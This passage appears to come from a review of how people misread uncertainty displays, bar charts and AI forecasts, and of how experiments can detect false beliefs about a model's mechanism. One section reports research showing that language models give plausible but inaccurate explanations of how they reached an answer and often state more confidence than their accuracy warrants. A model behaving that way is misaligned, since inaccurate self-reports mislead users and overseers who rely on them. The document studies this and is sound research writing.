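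Researchers gave the model a question and its own earlier answer, then a line break and a request to rate its confidence. The model might work out its confidence only when it reaches the request, or it might do so earlier and store the result. Because the model processes text in order, its internal activity at the line break can't depend on a request that comes later.

To find out which happens, the researchers copied the activity at the line break from a question with a low confidence rating into one with a high rating. The stated confidence fell, although the text of the question and answer stayed the same. Copying in the other direction raised it. Swaps between questions with similar ratings didn't shift confidence in this way.

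Kumaran and colleagues also blocked the model's access to particular parts of the text while it produced the rating. Blocking the question and answer had no more effect than blocking an irrelevant position, which changed the rating in about 10% of cases. With a shorter prompt, blocking the line break changed the rating in up to 21% of cases. The model therefore seems to evaluate its answer as soon as the answer is complete and retrieve that evaluation later. The effects were partial, and the researchers think other routes may also contribute.

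The evaluation includes more than the probabilities that a shaded display would show. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activity at the line break explained 38%. Stated confidence also provided information about accuracy. It scored 71% on the measure that Steyvers and colleagues used, where 50% is guessing, compared with 75% for the average token probability.

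So the interviewees who thought that confidence came from a check of the answer were partly right, at least for these models. But the models had no outside source in these tests, so if a model has learned the wrong year for the bridge, its evaluation depends on the same faulty training. The three models are also small by current standards, and the main tests didn't include written reasoning first, although most of the results held for a model that did reason this way.

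Other studies found that stated confidence also changes for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) collected models' confidence in each of four options, only one of which could be right. The four percentages should have added up to 100%, as a classifier's softmax percentages always do. When the researchers presented the answers as the model's own, the average total was between about 198% and 315%, depending on how they measured confidence. When they presented the answers as the user's, it was between 135% and 243%.

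In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) told three models to answer as an expert, a layperson or someone of a particular race, gender or age. The models' stated confidence followed stereotypes about these people, but the models' accuracy stayed the same. A fact-checker who begins a question with "You are an expert historian" may therefore get a more confident answer that is no more likely to be right.

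Sometimes a model has useful information that its stated confidence doesn't convey. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes small models that gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. Researchers could still partly separate right answers from wrong ones by analysing the models' internal activity.

Larger and newer models can also be overconfident. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested commercially available models and found that their confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. The models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. Models that reason before answering gave more nuanced confidence estimates.

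### When a model explains its own method

If a user asks a chatbot where its "fairly sure" came from, the model's description of its method may be wrong even when its answer is right. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the size of the sum while another worked out that it must end in 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it did the sum, it instead described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

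The model had learned to write explanations from text by people, who do carry the 1, but its training had produced a different way of adding. If the fact-checker asks the chatbot why it is fairly sure about 1932, it might similarly reply that several sources agree, because a person would justify the date that way. This could give the fact-checker the same false belief that some interviewees held about chatbots' confidence.

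This is compatible with the evidence that stated confidence carries information, because a model's confidence can depend on an internal evaluation even if the model can't describe how that evaluation works. Kumaran and colleagues consider their results consistent with other 2025 research from Anthropic that found some introspective awareness in language models. They leave open whether the process they identified counts as introspection in any stronger sense.

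## How experiments can detect false beliefs about mechanism

A chatbot's explanation of how it reached an answer can be plausible but wrong. People's accounts of how they think a model works can also be unreliable, partly because many people have never thought about it until a researcher asks. An experiment therefore has to find out what people believe without suggesting the belief to them.

### Why accuracy, trust and reliance are not enough

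Most experiments on uncertainty displays measure how accurately people read a probability, how much they trust the forecast, or how often they follow it. People with different beliefs about how the model works can score the same on all three measures.

An engineer who thinks that the 70 coloured figures in a display represent failed motors from an archive will report the same 70% chance of failure as one who knows that the model calculated it with a formula. Both can also make the same decision about stopping the motor.

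Opposite beliefs can also cancel out in an average. Suppose half of a group think the figures are real motors and follow the forecast 80% of the time, while the other half think the figures are random draws and follow it 60% of the time. The group averages 70%. If another group, with no opinion about the method, also averages 70% after seeing a plain percentage, the researchers would conclude that the format made no difference. When averages differ, the reason is often unclear. Lower trust in the Plinko board, for example, could come from a false belief about the balls or from a dislike of game shows.

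*Why Evaluating Uncertainty Visualization is Error Prone* (Hullman, 2016) describes a similar problem with probability judgements. People judging how reliably one bar exceeds another can ignore the error bars and look only at the gap between the two bars. This shortcut gives the right answer when large gaps are also reliable, and people may feel sure of their answer because the shortcut is easy. Hullman advises researchers to include cases where the shortcut fails, such as a small but reliable gap. DiBerardino and colleagues similarly point out that several different beliefs can produce the same series of responses in learning experiments.

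An accuracy or reliance score can expose a false belief, including one about mechanism, only if the experiment includes a situation in which that belief leads to a different answer than a correct belief would. Savelli and Joslyn asked participants for the most likely temperatures, and the answers showed that people were misreading the temperature range, which the average quality of their decisions would not have revealed.

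### Letting people explain in their own words

The simplest method is to ask people to describe what they see and where they think it came from. This can reveal beliefs that researchers might not have included in a list of wrong answers written in advance. *Revealing undergraduate biology students' conception of variability and error bars within graphing* (2026) quotes one student who wrote that error bars "indicate the highest data point and the lowest data point" and another who thought they showed that the data were statistically significant.

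Open descriptions are less useful for measuring how common a belief is, because a person who doesn't mention a belief may still hold it. Many people just repeat what is on the screen, as most students did when asked about the chance of rain.

When people think aloud, researchers can also hear a belief form or change while someone looks at the display. In the 13 election interviews, researchers learned this way that some people thought the model was running in front of them. But interviews take so long that samples are usually small. Suppose 20% of viewers hold a false belief and half of those would mention it. Each interview then has a 10% chance of revealing the belief, and 13 interviews have about a 25% chance of missing it (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25). If only 5% of viewers hold the belief, the chance of missing it rises to 72%.

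Talking may also change what people think. Someone who would otherwise have glanced at a dotplot for five seconds has to keep talking about it, and may invent an explanation just to have something to say. The interviews are still a good way to find beliefs worth testing on a larger sample.

### Offering plausible wrong answers

Multiple choice makes it practical to question hundreds of people, and everyone has to consider the same possibilities. It works best when the wrong answers come from things people have said. For the factory display, the options might be that the model compared this motor with past motors, put its readings into a formula, combined the votes of several models or used answers from a panel of engineers.

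People with no opinion will pick whichever answer sounds most reasonable. An "I don't know" option reduces this problem, though some people avoid it because they don't want to look ignorant. Researchers can also include an answer that nobody has any reason to believe, such as that the motor's manufacturer phones in the estimate. The share of people who choose it gives a rough idea of how many are guessing.

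A better check is to ask the same question of people who know that a model predicts motor failures but have never seen the display. If 30% of them choose the answer about past motors, and 35% of those who saw the icon array do, the array has added only about 5 percentage points. Most of those who chose that answer after seeing the array would have chosen it anyway, perhaps because a mechanic would compare a motor with earlier ones.

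### What drawings revealed about bar charts

Research on ordinary bar charts provides the clearest example of a new method exposing a hidden belief. These studies concern the data behind an average, which is simpler than how a model makes a forecast, but the methods apply to both.

Newman and Scholl (2012) showed people a bar whose height represented an average and asked how likely a particular value was to belong to the underlying data. If a bar reaches 40, the values 35 and 45 are equally far from the average, so they should be equally likely if the data are spread symmetrically around it. People rated values inside the bar as more likely than equally distant values outside it, which Newman and Scholl called the within-the-bar bias. The usual explanation is that a bar looks like a solid object, which draws attention to the area inside it.

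Kerns and Wilmer (2021) asked people to draw 20 dots for each bar, showing individual values that could have produced the average. About one person in five put all or nearly all of the dots inside the bar, as if its tip were the highest value in the data. The researchers named this the bar-tip limit error and counted a drawing as an error if at least 16 of its 20 dots were inside the bar.

*Reading bar graphs is harder than we thought* (Better Posters, 2022), an account of the study for scientists who design posters, reports that the error was about as common among people who had correctly defined an average and located it on the same chart. These people could identify the bar's tip as the average, yet they drew all the data below it, which is impossible. They would have passed a comprehension question about the bar's height. People with more general education made the error about as often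 as others, while those who had taken more statistics courses made it less often.

In *The Uniformity Fallacy*, Wilmer and Kerns (2025) repeated the drawing task with four bar charts from introductory psychology textbooks. Of the 170 people from 20 countries who finished, 134 followed the instructions well enough to include. They produced 520 usable drawings.

| What the drawing showed | Drawings | Share |
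|---|---|---|
| Bar-tip limit error only | 82 | 16% |
| Flat spread only | 125 | 24% |
| Both | 57 | 11% |
| Neither | 256 | 49% |

The second error, which Wilmer and Kerns call the uniformity fallacy, is to draw extreme values about as often as values near the average. They measured it with kurtosis, a statistic that is higher for distributions with long tails. A flat distribution has a kurtosis of 1.8 and a bell curve has one of 3. Wilmer and Kerns rescaled the statistic so that these became 0 and 50, which is equivalent to

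score = 50 × (kurtosis − 1.8) / 1.2.

They counted any drawing that scored 0 or below as an error. The error rate depends a good deal on this cutoff because the scores form a continuous spread with a peak near 0. A cutoff of 25, halfway between flat and bell-shaped, would raise the rate from 35% to 68%. The rate for the bar-tip limit error is less sensitive to the cutoff, since people in the earlier study tended to put their dots either evenly around the tip or almost entirely below it.

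Some flat drawings may also reflect the task, because evenly spaced dots are easy to draw and someone who has no idea what the data looked like still has to put down 20 dots. But people who drew flat spreads for one chart tended to draw them for the others, with an average correlation of 0.63. The average correlation across charts for the bar-tip measure was 0.70. The two measures were almost unrelated (0.05), so they seem to capture separate mistakes. People who were more confident about where they had put their dots also tended to draw flatter, less accurate spreads.

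### A bias in everyone or an error by a few

The drawings led to a dispute over what Newman and Scholl had found. A rating scale can make a large error by a few people look like a small bias shared by everyone. Suppose 80% of people rate the inside and outside values equally, at 5 out of 9, while 20% mistake the bar's tip for the limit of the data and rate the inside value 7 and the outside value 2. The averages are 5.4 and 4.4. Someone who saw only these averages might conclude that people in general rate values inside the bar slightly higher.

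Cui, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Bar Tip Limit Error and Characteristics of Drawn Data Distributions*, agree with Kerns and Wilmer. They argue that the apparent general bias is an error made by a minority, between 20.6% and 27% of people in earlier data sets. They think these people mistake a chart of averages for a chart of counts, where a bar does contain everything it represents.

Reimann (2024) disagrees in *Perception of means in bar charts*, reporting an online experiment in which people still rated a point inside the bar as more likely than one outside it, even after everyone who made the bar-tip limit error was excluded. Telling people that data can fall on both sides of the tip reduced the bias only slightly. If Reimann's test for the error caught everyone who made it, the weaker bias must exist separately from the error. If the test missed some of them, their ratings could account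 for part of the remaining bias.

The attention explanation also has difficulties. In *Estimating Bar Graph Averages* (2021), estimates shifted away from the bar when it was low and the data varied more than slightly. If the bar only drew attention inwards, a low bar should have shifted estimates in the same direction as a high one, or not at all.

Another result supports the idea that people read the top of a bar as the upper limit of the data. In *The Paradox of Certainty*, 157 students estimated averages from different charts. They were least accurate with bar charts, even though these showed the average explicitly, and many placed the average at the middle of the bar. That would make sense if they thought the data ran from the bottom of the bar to the top.

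Both sides could be right if a minority make the large error and others have a milder bias. But a drawing with every dot inside the bar doesn't show why the person drew it that way. They may think the bar is a pile of counted things, as Cui and colleagues suggest, or that it shows the range from zero to the highest score. Researchers could distinguish these beliefs by asking whether the bar would get taller if they tested another 20 people who got exactly the same scores as the first 20. Someone who thinks the bar is a count should say yes, and someone who thinks it shows a range should say no.

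Drawing could also reveal people's beliefs about forecasting models. Researchers might ask the factory engineers to sketch the steps between the motor's sensors and the 70 coloured figures. If an engineer drew a filing cabinet of records on old motors, without being prompted with the idea, that would be fairly strong evidence that the engineer believed the model searches an archive.

### How a question can create the belief

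Hullman warns that people usually construct a probability judgement when a researcher asks for one, instead of reporting one they already had, so the method of asking can change the answer. Hullman cites Goldstein and Rothschild, who had people build a whole distribution on screen by dragging markers into bins. Their answers were more accurate than those of people who had to state the distribution's median or extremes. But when people construct a range that should contain the answer with a given probability, they tend to make it too narrow. They show less bias when they evaluate ranges that somebody else has supplied.

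A different problem with rating scales is that people tend to use each category about equally often, whatever they are rating. If researchers ask people to rate from one to seven how likely it is that the model used past cases, answers near the middle could reflect this habit as much as real doubt.

Cui and colleagues tested how much the wording of the instructions matters in the drawing task. They suspected that the original instructions, which mentioned values that could be averaged, had encouraged people to draw dots symmetrically around the tip. They gave each of 148 students one of three versions of the instructions and interviewed them briefly afterwards.

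| Instruction | Bar-tip limit error | Average range of the dots | Expressed confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw dots that could be part of the data | 16% | 43.5 | 28% |
| The same, keeping the average and variation in mind | 22% | 50.0 | 42% |
| The same, with a note that the axis shows all possible values | 28% | 54.0 | 13% |

The differences in the error rate could easily be due to chance, but students who read the longest instruction spread their dots over a significantly wider range than those who read the shortest. If the researchers had been measuring how much variation people imagine in data, they would have got three different answers, and part of the difference would have come from their own reminder that data vary.

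The interviews also show that it is hard to count what people say. Students who made the bar-tip limit error mentioned trying to reproduce the average much less often (18%) than those who didn't (55%), which fits the idea that the two groups understood the bar differently. But only about 5% of the explanations mentioned drawing dots along the edge of the bar, and two coders agreed about that category in 90% of the explanations they both read. Two people who each applied the label to 5% of explanations at random would agree about as often, since both would usually leave it off. The same problem would arise with a rare belief about a model, so researchers need a measure of agreement that allows for chance.

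Some good practices for asking about probability could bias a study of beliefs about mechanism. Hullman recommends asking "How many times, out of 100?" because people answer such questions more consistently than questions about percentages. But an engineer who has just imagined 100 repetitions may be more likely to think that the model counted 100 cases. The slider in the bus experiment, which converted each answer into dots, would carry the same risk. Researchers who need to ask both kinds of question should ask about the mechanism first.

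A leading question, such as "How many of the past motors shown here had failed?", is worse because it implies to the engineer that the figures represent past motors. Even a fair multiple-choice list introduces ideas, so what people write after reading it is weak evidence of what they thought before.

People may not always make up their answers on the spot. DiBerardino and colleagues found that students' drawings of where Plinko balls would land were fairly stable over time. But a belief made up on the spot could also come out the same way each time if it follows from something more lasting, such as experience with real board games. For an overseer, such a belief may matter as much as one they already held, because they will also have to work out what the model is doing when a sensor comes loose or a forecast looks strange.

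### Asking what would change

Transfer questions are about what the model would do in a changed situation. They get closest to what an overseer needs to know, because people who imagine different mechanisms should answer them differently. They also don't have to name the mechanism. For example, an experimenter can ask, "The factory deletes its records of past motors, and nobody adjusts the model. Could the 70% change?" without mentioning similar cases or counting.

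The last condition matters because a formula gets its weights from past motors. Deleting the records could change the forecast if somebody then refitted the formula, but not if the weights stayed the same. Without this condition, an engineer who understands the model might answer yes because they expect a refit, and researchers would mark the answer wrong.

People can also get a yes-or-no question right by guessing, and some tend to say yes to anything. A second question with the opposite pattern of answers helps. For example, experimenters can ask whether the motor's predicted chance of failure will keep rising as its temperature climbs beyond any in the records. The answer is roughly no for an archive search and yes for a formula that gives heat a positive weight.

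| Question | Archive search | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Could deleting the records change the forecast? | Yes | No |
| Will the forecast keep rising beyond the hottest recorded motor? | No | Yes |

Someone who says yes to both questions has not shown a consistent belief in either mechanism. Guessing gives a one in four chance of getting both right.

A wrong answer can also come from faulty reasoning rather than a false belief. To measure how often this happens, researchers could tell a separate group exactly how the model works and then ask them the same questions. If only 80% of that group answer correctly, 75% would be a strong result for people who saw an ordinary display.

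### A complete experiment

These methods work best together, in an order that keeps later questions from affecting earlier answers. The following design tests whether an icon array makes people think a model has counted similar past cases. Its percentages are illustrative.

The researchers recruit factory engineers and show each one a forecast of a 70% chance that a motor will fail this week. The forecast comes from the archive search for half of the engineers and from the formula for the other half. The researchers choose a motor for which both models give exactly 70%, so everyone sees the same predictive distribution.

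Half of each group sees an icon array with 70 coloured figures, and the other half reads "There is a 70% chance that this motor will fail this week." The experimenter assigns participants at random to the resulting four groups. Two more groups could read "70 in 100" in words, which would help to show whether any effect comes from the picture or from the count.

Everyone can also open a short note about how their model handles a motor's readings. Without some such clue, an engineer could not tell which model produced the 70%, and the experiment could show only how people guess.

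The engineers then answer on separate screens and can't go back:

1. They describe in their own words how the system arrived at what they saw.
2. They choose from a shuffled list of processes that includes "I don't know".
3. They say whether deleting the records could change the forecast, and whether it would keep rising for a hotter motor.

The people who code the descriptions shouldn't know which display or model each engineer saw. A random half of the engineers could skip the second screen. If their answers on the third screen differ from the other engineers' answers, the list of processes probably influenced those who saw it.

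Suppose that, after seeing the icon array, 60% of engineers choose past motors when the model really uses them, and 45% choose past motors when it uses the formula. The first figure looks encouraging on its own, but many people would have given that answer either way. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to measure how well people distinguish a signal from noise, combines the two figures into a sensitivity score called d′:

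d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.45) ≈ 0.25 − (−0.13) = 0.38.

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. A d′ of 0 means people choose past motors equally often for both models. Rates of 69% and 31% would give a d′ of about 1, so 0.38 is low.

We can reasonably assume that anyone who would choose past motors for the formula would also choose them for the archive search. Then 45 of every 60 engineers who are right about the archive search would have given the same answer about the formula, so three-quarters of the correct answers don't depend on what the model does.

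The comparison with the sentence might look like this:

| Display | Chose past motors when the model used them | Chose past motors when it used a formula | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon array | 60% | 45% | 0.38 |
| Sentence | 38% | 25% | 0.37 |

The engineers are about equally bad at telling the two models apart with either display. But the icon array makes them more likely to think the model uses past motors, whether or not it does. If the researchers had tested only the archive model, they would have concluded that the icon array helps people understand the model.

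*Introducing hat graphs* (2019) found a similar pattern when comparing bar charts with a proposed alternative, the hat graph. When both designs used the same axes, people's ratings followed the real size of a difference about equally closely. But bar charts led people to overestimate the difference by 7% on average, and hat graphs by 2%.

A d′ of 0.38 could mean that all the engineers have a vague idea of how their model works. The same percentages would also appear if 15% had read the note and knew the answer, while the other 85% chose past motors 53% of the time whatever the model was. The bar-chart ratings have a similar ambiguity, because a large error by a few people can look like a small bias in everyone. Asking each engineer several transfer questions would help distinguish the two cases, because a well-informed 15% should get nearly all of them right.

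The deletion question also helps show whether the engineers believe their own answers. Most of those who wrongly chose past motors for the formula should expect the forecast to depend on the records if they believe that answer. If they are no more likely to expect this than the other engineers, many of them were probably guessing when they chose from the list.

### How many people it takes

The main comparison is between the two groups whose model uses the formula. If 25% of those who read the sentence wrongly choose past motors, and 45% of those who saw the icon array do, the researchers need enough people to distinguish this rise from chance. For a standard 5% significance test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the approximate number in each group is

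n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two percentages written as decimals. With 0.25 and 0.45, this gives about 85. A slightly more exact formula gives 89, so the researchers should plan for about 90 people per group, or 360 in all four. Some will give unusable answers. Wilmer and Kerns could use 79% of their participants, and at that rate the researchers would have to recruit about 114 people per group.

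Detecting smaller differences takes many more people. To find out whether the engineers who saw the icon array can tell the models apart at all, an experiment has to detect the difference between 45% and 60%, which takes about 170 people per group. In Cui and colleagues' experiment, the error rate ranged from 16% to 28% depending on the instructions. Reliably detecting that difference would take about 180 students per group, but they had roughly 50. Their result is therefore weak evidence that wording has no effect on the error.

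Comparing d′ between displays is even harder. With 90 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.75 or more. A design team will need a much larger sample, or will need to have each engineer judge several forecasts from each model, to learn whether a new display helps engineers tell the models apart and not just whether it makes them less inclined to imagine past motors.

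## Which explanation designs reduce false beliefs

Researchers could also test a remedy with an experiment like the one with the factory engineers, by giving one group a display with an explanation and another group the same display without it. Designers have tried five main remedies. Most of the evidence concerns misread marks and ranges, and very little concerns false beliefs about how a model works.

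| Remedy | Error it addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Say what a mark stands for | Taking a dot for a vote | Weak. Notes seemed to help on an election website, but nobody tested the same charts without them. A key did not stop people misreading temperature ranges. |
| Say how the model made the prediction | Believing in a process the model doesn't use | Almost none. Designers have written such notes without testing what readers believe afterwards. |
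| Replace the picture with text | Reading a temperature range as a high and a low | Strong for this one error, though it all comes from one research group. |
| Show a different quantity, or add a second display | Taking a confidence interval for the spread of outcomes | Strong. Large randomised experiments, some with experts. |
| Teach the viewer | Judging a place by whether a hurricane track crosses it | Moderate. Instructions reduced the error but did not remove it. |

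### When a precise average looks like a sure thing

Readers often mistake a confidence interval for the spread of individual outcomes. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, measured how much this mistake distorts their judgement. Participants imagined trying to slide a boulder farther across ice than an equally skilled opponent, for a prize of 250 "Ice Dollars". They could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, compared with 100 metres for the standard one. The standard deviation of individual slides was about 15 metres with both boulders, so the special boulder would win only 57% of the time.

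Because each average came from 1,000 simulated slides, the 95% confidence intervals were only about 2 metres wide and didn't overlap. The 95% prediction intervals were about 60 metres wide and overlapped almost completely. People who saw the confidence intervals thought the special boulder would win 86% of the time, while those who saw the prediction intervals said 67%. The first group would also pay more to rent it, an average of 80 Ice Dollars compared with 50. Both prices were too high, because raising the chance of winning from 50% to 57% is worth only 17.5 Ice Dollars.

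A second experiment, with 1,830 people in the analysis, added two displays. One was an animation that showed a single slide of each boulder per frame. The other kept the confidence intervals but stretched the axis to cover the full range of slides. People were willing to pay 88 Ice Dollars with the ordinary confidence intervals, 70 with the stretched axis, 52 with the prediction intervals and 49 with the animation. The last two didn't differ significantly, so people don't seem to need to see individual outcomes if the interval shows how much those outcomes vary.

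Participants also placed 100 balls on a scale to show where they expected 100 slides to land. Those who had seen either version of the confidence intervals placed the balls too close together, with a standard deviation of about 11 metres. Someone who mistook a confidence interval for the whole spread would have placed them much closer still, with a standard deviation of about half a metre. As with the bar-chart ratings, the average doesn't show whether everyone somewhat underestimated the variation or only some people made that mistake.

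This is good evidence for showing prediction intervals to people who care about a single outcome, such as a rider waiting for one bus. But a transit planner who wants to know whether one route is faster on average needs the confidence interval, and a difference of 4 metres is hard to see on a scale that covers 60 metres.

### Adding the missing information in words

In Hofman and colleagues' first experiment, half of the participants read a caption that described both confidence intervals and prediction intervals, regardless of which kind their chart showed. The caption narrowed the difference in price between the two charts from 30 Ice Dollars to 18. The price fell from 80 to 72 among people who saw confidence intervals and rose from 50 to 54 among those who saw prediction intervals. That rise was away from the right answer, but it was small enough that it could easily be chance.

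The caption apparently corrected people's estimates of the chance of winning more than it corrected the price they would pay. It reduced the difference between the two groups' estimates from 1.29 to 0.40 standard deviations of individual answers, but the difference in price only from 0.57 to 0.36.

In *Not a panacea*, adding averages, standard deviations and a measure of effect size to research abstracts didn't systematically reduce medical students' misconceptions. The one exception was a topic whose abstract described a tiny effect in a large sample. On that topic, at least 61% of students inferred that a result mattered clinically because it was statistically significant, but fewer made this mistake when they could see the effect size. This exception is uncertain because the numbers in the abstract didn't match its wording.

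### Experts and double displays

Even experts can confuse uncertainty about an average with the spread of individual outcomes. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023) reports three randomised experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Participants who saw only the uncertainty about the average overestimated how much a treatment would help, while those who also saw the spread of individual outcomes judged the results more accurately.

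Showing both kinds of uncertainty is therefore a reasonable default when a designer doesn't know what decision the reader faces. But an added mark can distract readers from the uncertainty. In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) tested intervals, smooth curves, quantile dotplots and animated outcomes, each with and without a mark for the average. Adding the average slightly biased people's estimates and decisions, probably because viewers compare the distance between two averages and pay less attention to the spread around them.

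### Separating a forecast's spread from confidence in the model

A display can also separate the spread of a prediction from doubts about the model itself. If an expert has an opinion about a risk that nobody has calculated, such as the chance that the factory's wear simulation is wrong, a designer can put that opinion next to the chart.

Padilla, Powell and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, tested this with forecasts of overnight temperatures. Participants decided how to use resources in a scenario about emergency aid for alpaca farmers in Peru, whose animals can die in severe cold. Participants saw a quantile dotplot of the predicted low, sometimes with a statement of the forecaster's confidence. They made more cautious decisions when the forecaster was less confident and when the dots were more spread out. They evidently used both kinds of information, and Padilla and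 colleagues recommend giving both whenever possible.

*Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, August 2026) extended the idea to forecasts that change over time, using three experiments with 923 people in total. Each participant played an electricity grid operator who had to decide whether to switch off a circuit before strong wind could start a fire. A line chart showed the wind speed for the past hour and a shaded range for the next one. Some charts also had a label for the forecasters' confidence, such as low or high.

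The written labels changed people's decisions, and some graphic versions that used colour, transparency or blur had similar effects. A designer with little space could therefore use a graphic version instead, though Fygenson and colleagues warn that blurring a line can hide exactly where an interval ends.

These experiments show that people respond to a confidence label, but they are weaker evidence that the label improves decisions. In the wind experiments, a correct decision earned 5 cents, switching off the circuit cost 2 cents, and leaving it on in a wind above 50 mph cost 10 cents. Switching off therefore earned more on average when the chance of such a wind was above 35%. The researchers set the outcomes to match the charts, so a wind with a 25% chance of passing 50 mph did so 25% of the time. A participant could have ignored the labels and earned just as much, unless the forecasts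 with a low-confidence label also failed more often.

"Low confidence" also doesn't make clear what readers should change. Doubt about a forecast of light wind is a reason to worry more, while doubt about a forecast of a gale is a reason to worry slightly less. The label doesn't give the reason for the forecasters' doubt either. An engineer who sees "70%, low confidence" can't tell whether a sensor has failed or the motor is an unusual model, and these problems call for different responses.

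The name of the shaded range in the wind charts can also confuse readers. Fygenson and colleagues call it a 50% confidence interval, but they made it from 200 simulated courses of the wind, so it shows a spread of possible outcomes, which most researchers would call a prediction interval. A reader who knows the textbook definitions would do better to check how the designer calculated the range than to rely on its name.

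### Captions under inflation forecasts

In July 2026 the Bank of England published *Anchors aweigh?* (McMahon, Naylor and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that tested six formats for showing uncertainty about inflation. The participants were 300 members of the British public and 75 experts, including central bank staff and financial journalists. Each format had its own caption, so the experiment compares combinations of pictures and words and doesn't test the captions alone.

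One format showed nine dots for each period, and participants read that each dot was the outcome one expert forecaster considered most likely. Closely spaced dots therefore show that the forecasters agree, not that they are right. But when asked how much uncertainty the chart showed, many people and some of the experts said it was low.

The caption had correctly explained what a dot was, so the label seems to have left the judgement unchanged. But the question was ambiguous, and someone who saw nine dots in a tight group may have meant only that the forecasters hardly disagreed, which was true. It would have been clearer to ask how likely inflation was to end up outside the range of the dots.

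The fan chart, in which shaded bands widen around a central line, did best overall at conveying both the likely outcome and the uncertainty. According to its caption, the shading reflected the chance of other outcomes "based on past forecast mistakes". The National Hurricane Center also sizes its cone from past forecast errors. McMahon and colleagues tested whether people understood the central forecast and its uncertainty, but not whether they understood where the shading came from.

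In the second part of the study, 1,600 people saw either a fan chart or a single predicted value, then learned that the forecast had missed. The public generally thought inflation was more predictable than it is, but people who saw fan charts learned to expect a more realistic range. Their expectations also moved less after the forecast failed. This supports showing a range to people who will see many forecasts, since some of those forecasts are bound to be wrong.

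### Explaining a late swing in the vote

A live display of an election count raises a similar problem, because viewers try to explain why the numbers move. In 2020, Pennsylvania's count shifted late towards Joe Biden because officials processed and reported batches of postal votes later, and those votes favoured Democrats. Some Americans took the shift as evidence of fraud.

Cai and colleagues designed their 2024 dashboard partly to prevent this kind of mistake. It showed how many votes officials had yet to count, and it forecast how the totals might change. Next to the forecasts, the team explained in writing how the counting process can produce trends. They showed the dashboard to 308 people during the election and found that the live forecasts slightly increased confidence in the count and slightly reduced belief in evidence of fraud.

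This study comes closer than most to testing whether an explanation reduces a false belief about mechanism, because belief in fraud is a belief about how the numbers were produced. But the belief was about how votes were counted, not how the forecasting model worked. The reported effects are also those of the live forecasts, so we can't tell from them how much the written explanations contributed.

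Interviews with 11 members of the public, held while the team was designing the dashboard, suggest that an explanation alone may not be enough. Some interviewees remained suspicious of the Pennsylvania shift even with the information about postal votes. Someone who already suspects fraud may not believe the explanation, and clearer wording is unlikely to change that. Explaining the process before people see the trend may help. Cai and colleagues cite research by Lockhart and others in which telling voters in advance about legitimate delays improved their trust in the election.

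### Where readers find the explanation

An explanation can't help people who never see it. Yang and colleagues explained their method on the landing page of the 2022 election website, below a map of the United States, and more than 60% of participants may never have scrolled down to it. They listed the polls on each state's page, below the forecast, and only a little over 10% of participants may never have scrolled to that list.

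The position of the text probably explains much of this difference, but the participants' instructions also matter. To get paid, they had to click on their state, look at its forecast and answer questions on that page, so they had no reason to stay on the landing page after finding the map. Ordinary visitors might explore more or leave sooner. Participants who scrolled past a section also may not have read it.

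Some participants knew roughly what the forecast used. Of the 1,059 responses before the election, 88 cited the use of polls as a reason to trust the forecast, and 83 cited distrust of polls or their sources as a reason not to. Other participants complained that the site didn't explain its method, though some of them may have missed the section explaining it.

After the experiments with invented elections, Yang and colleagues recommended a layout that puts more of the explanation near the forecast. Readers first see a written summary, in which one candidate wins "85 in 100 outcomes" and probably gets between 230 and 385 electoral votes. They then see a short phrase explaining that a dot is one possible outcome, followed by the dotplot. The page also has a one-sentence description of the method (the model computes 30,000 equally likely outcomes) and a link to a fuller explanation.

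With this order, readers learn what a dot means before they see a hundred of them, and people who dislike charts can stop after the summary. But the recommendation is based on how much 498 people trusted each format, not on what they believed about the forecast. Participants also saw either the summary or the dotplot as the headline forecast, never both, so the combined layout still needs to be tested.

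The sentence about the method probably has too little detail to correct a false belief about how the model works. A reader who thinks each dot is a poll could learn that the model computes 30,000 outcomes and still not know how it uses the polls. A more useful version might be, "The model first combines all the polls, then generates thousands of possible results. Every dot depends on every poll." This adds only a few words and would help a news editor who learns that a polling company invented its results.

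### What the remedies cost

*Engaging with uncertainty when engagement is uncertain* describes reducing viewers' mental effort as a guiding aim in designing uncertainty displays. A note about the model works against that aim because it gives people more to read. The range itself can also be harder to understand than a single value. In the Bank of England's experiment, members of the public rated a fan chart 4.1 out of 7 for ease of understanding, compared with 4.9 for a single predicted value.

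People do not necessarily learn more from the displays they like. On the 2022 website, 23% of first impressions of the Plinko board were positive, compared with 9% for the paired dotplots. Yet 37% of those who saw the paired dotplots described a takeaway from the forecast, compared with 25% for the single dotplot. A newsroom that judges displays only by popularity could easily drop one that gets more readers to think about the forecast.

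Notes can also correct what people say about a chart without correcting how they use it, which is the gap that Boone and colleagues described between explicit and actionable knowledge of hurricane maps. One response is to change the picture instead of explaining it, as Yang and colleagues did when they widened the displayed forecasts because people exaggerate a favourite's chances. If p is the model's probability, the displayed probability is roughly

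displayed = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) / β),

where Φ converts a position on a standard bell curve into a probability and β measures how much people exaggerate. The team estimated β at 2.02 for dotplots, so a candidate with an 85% chance of winning would get only about 70 of the 100 dots.

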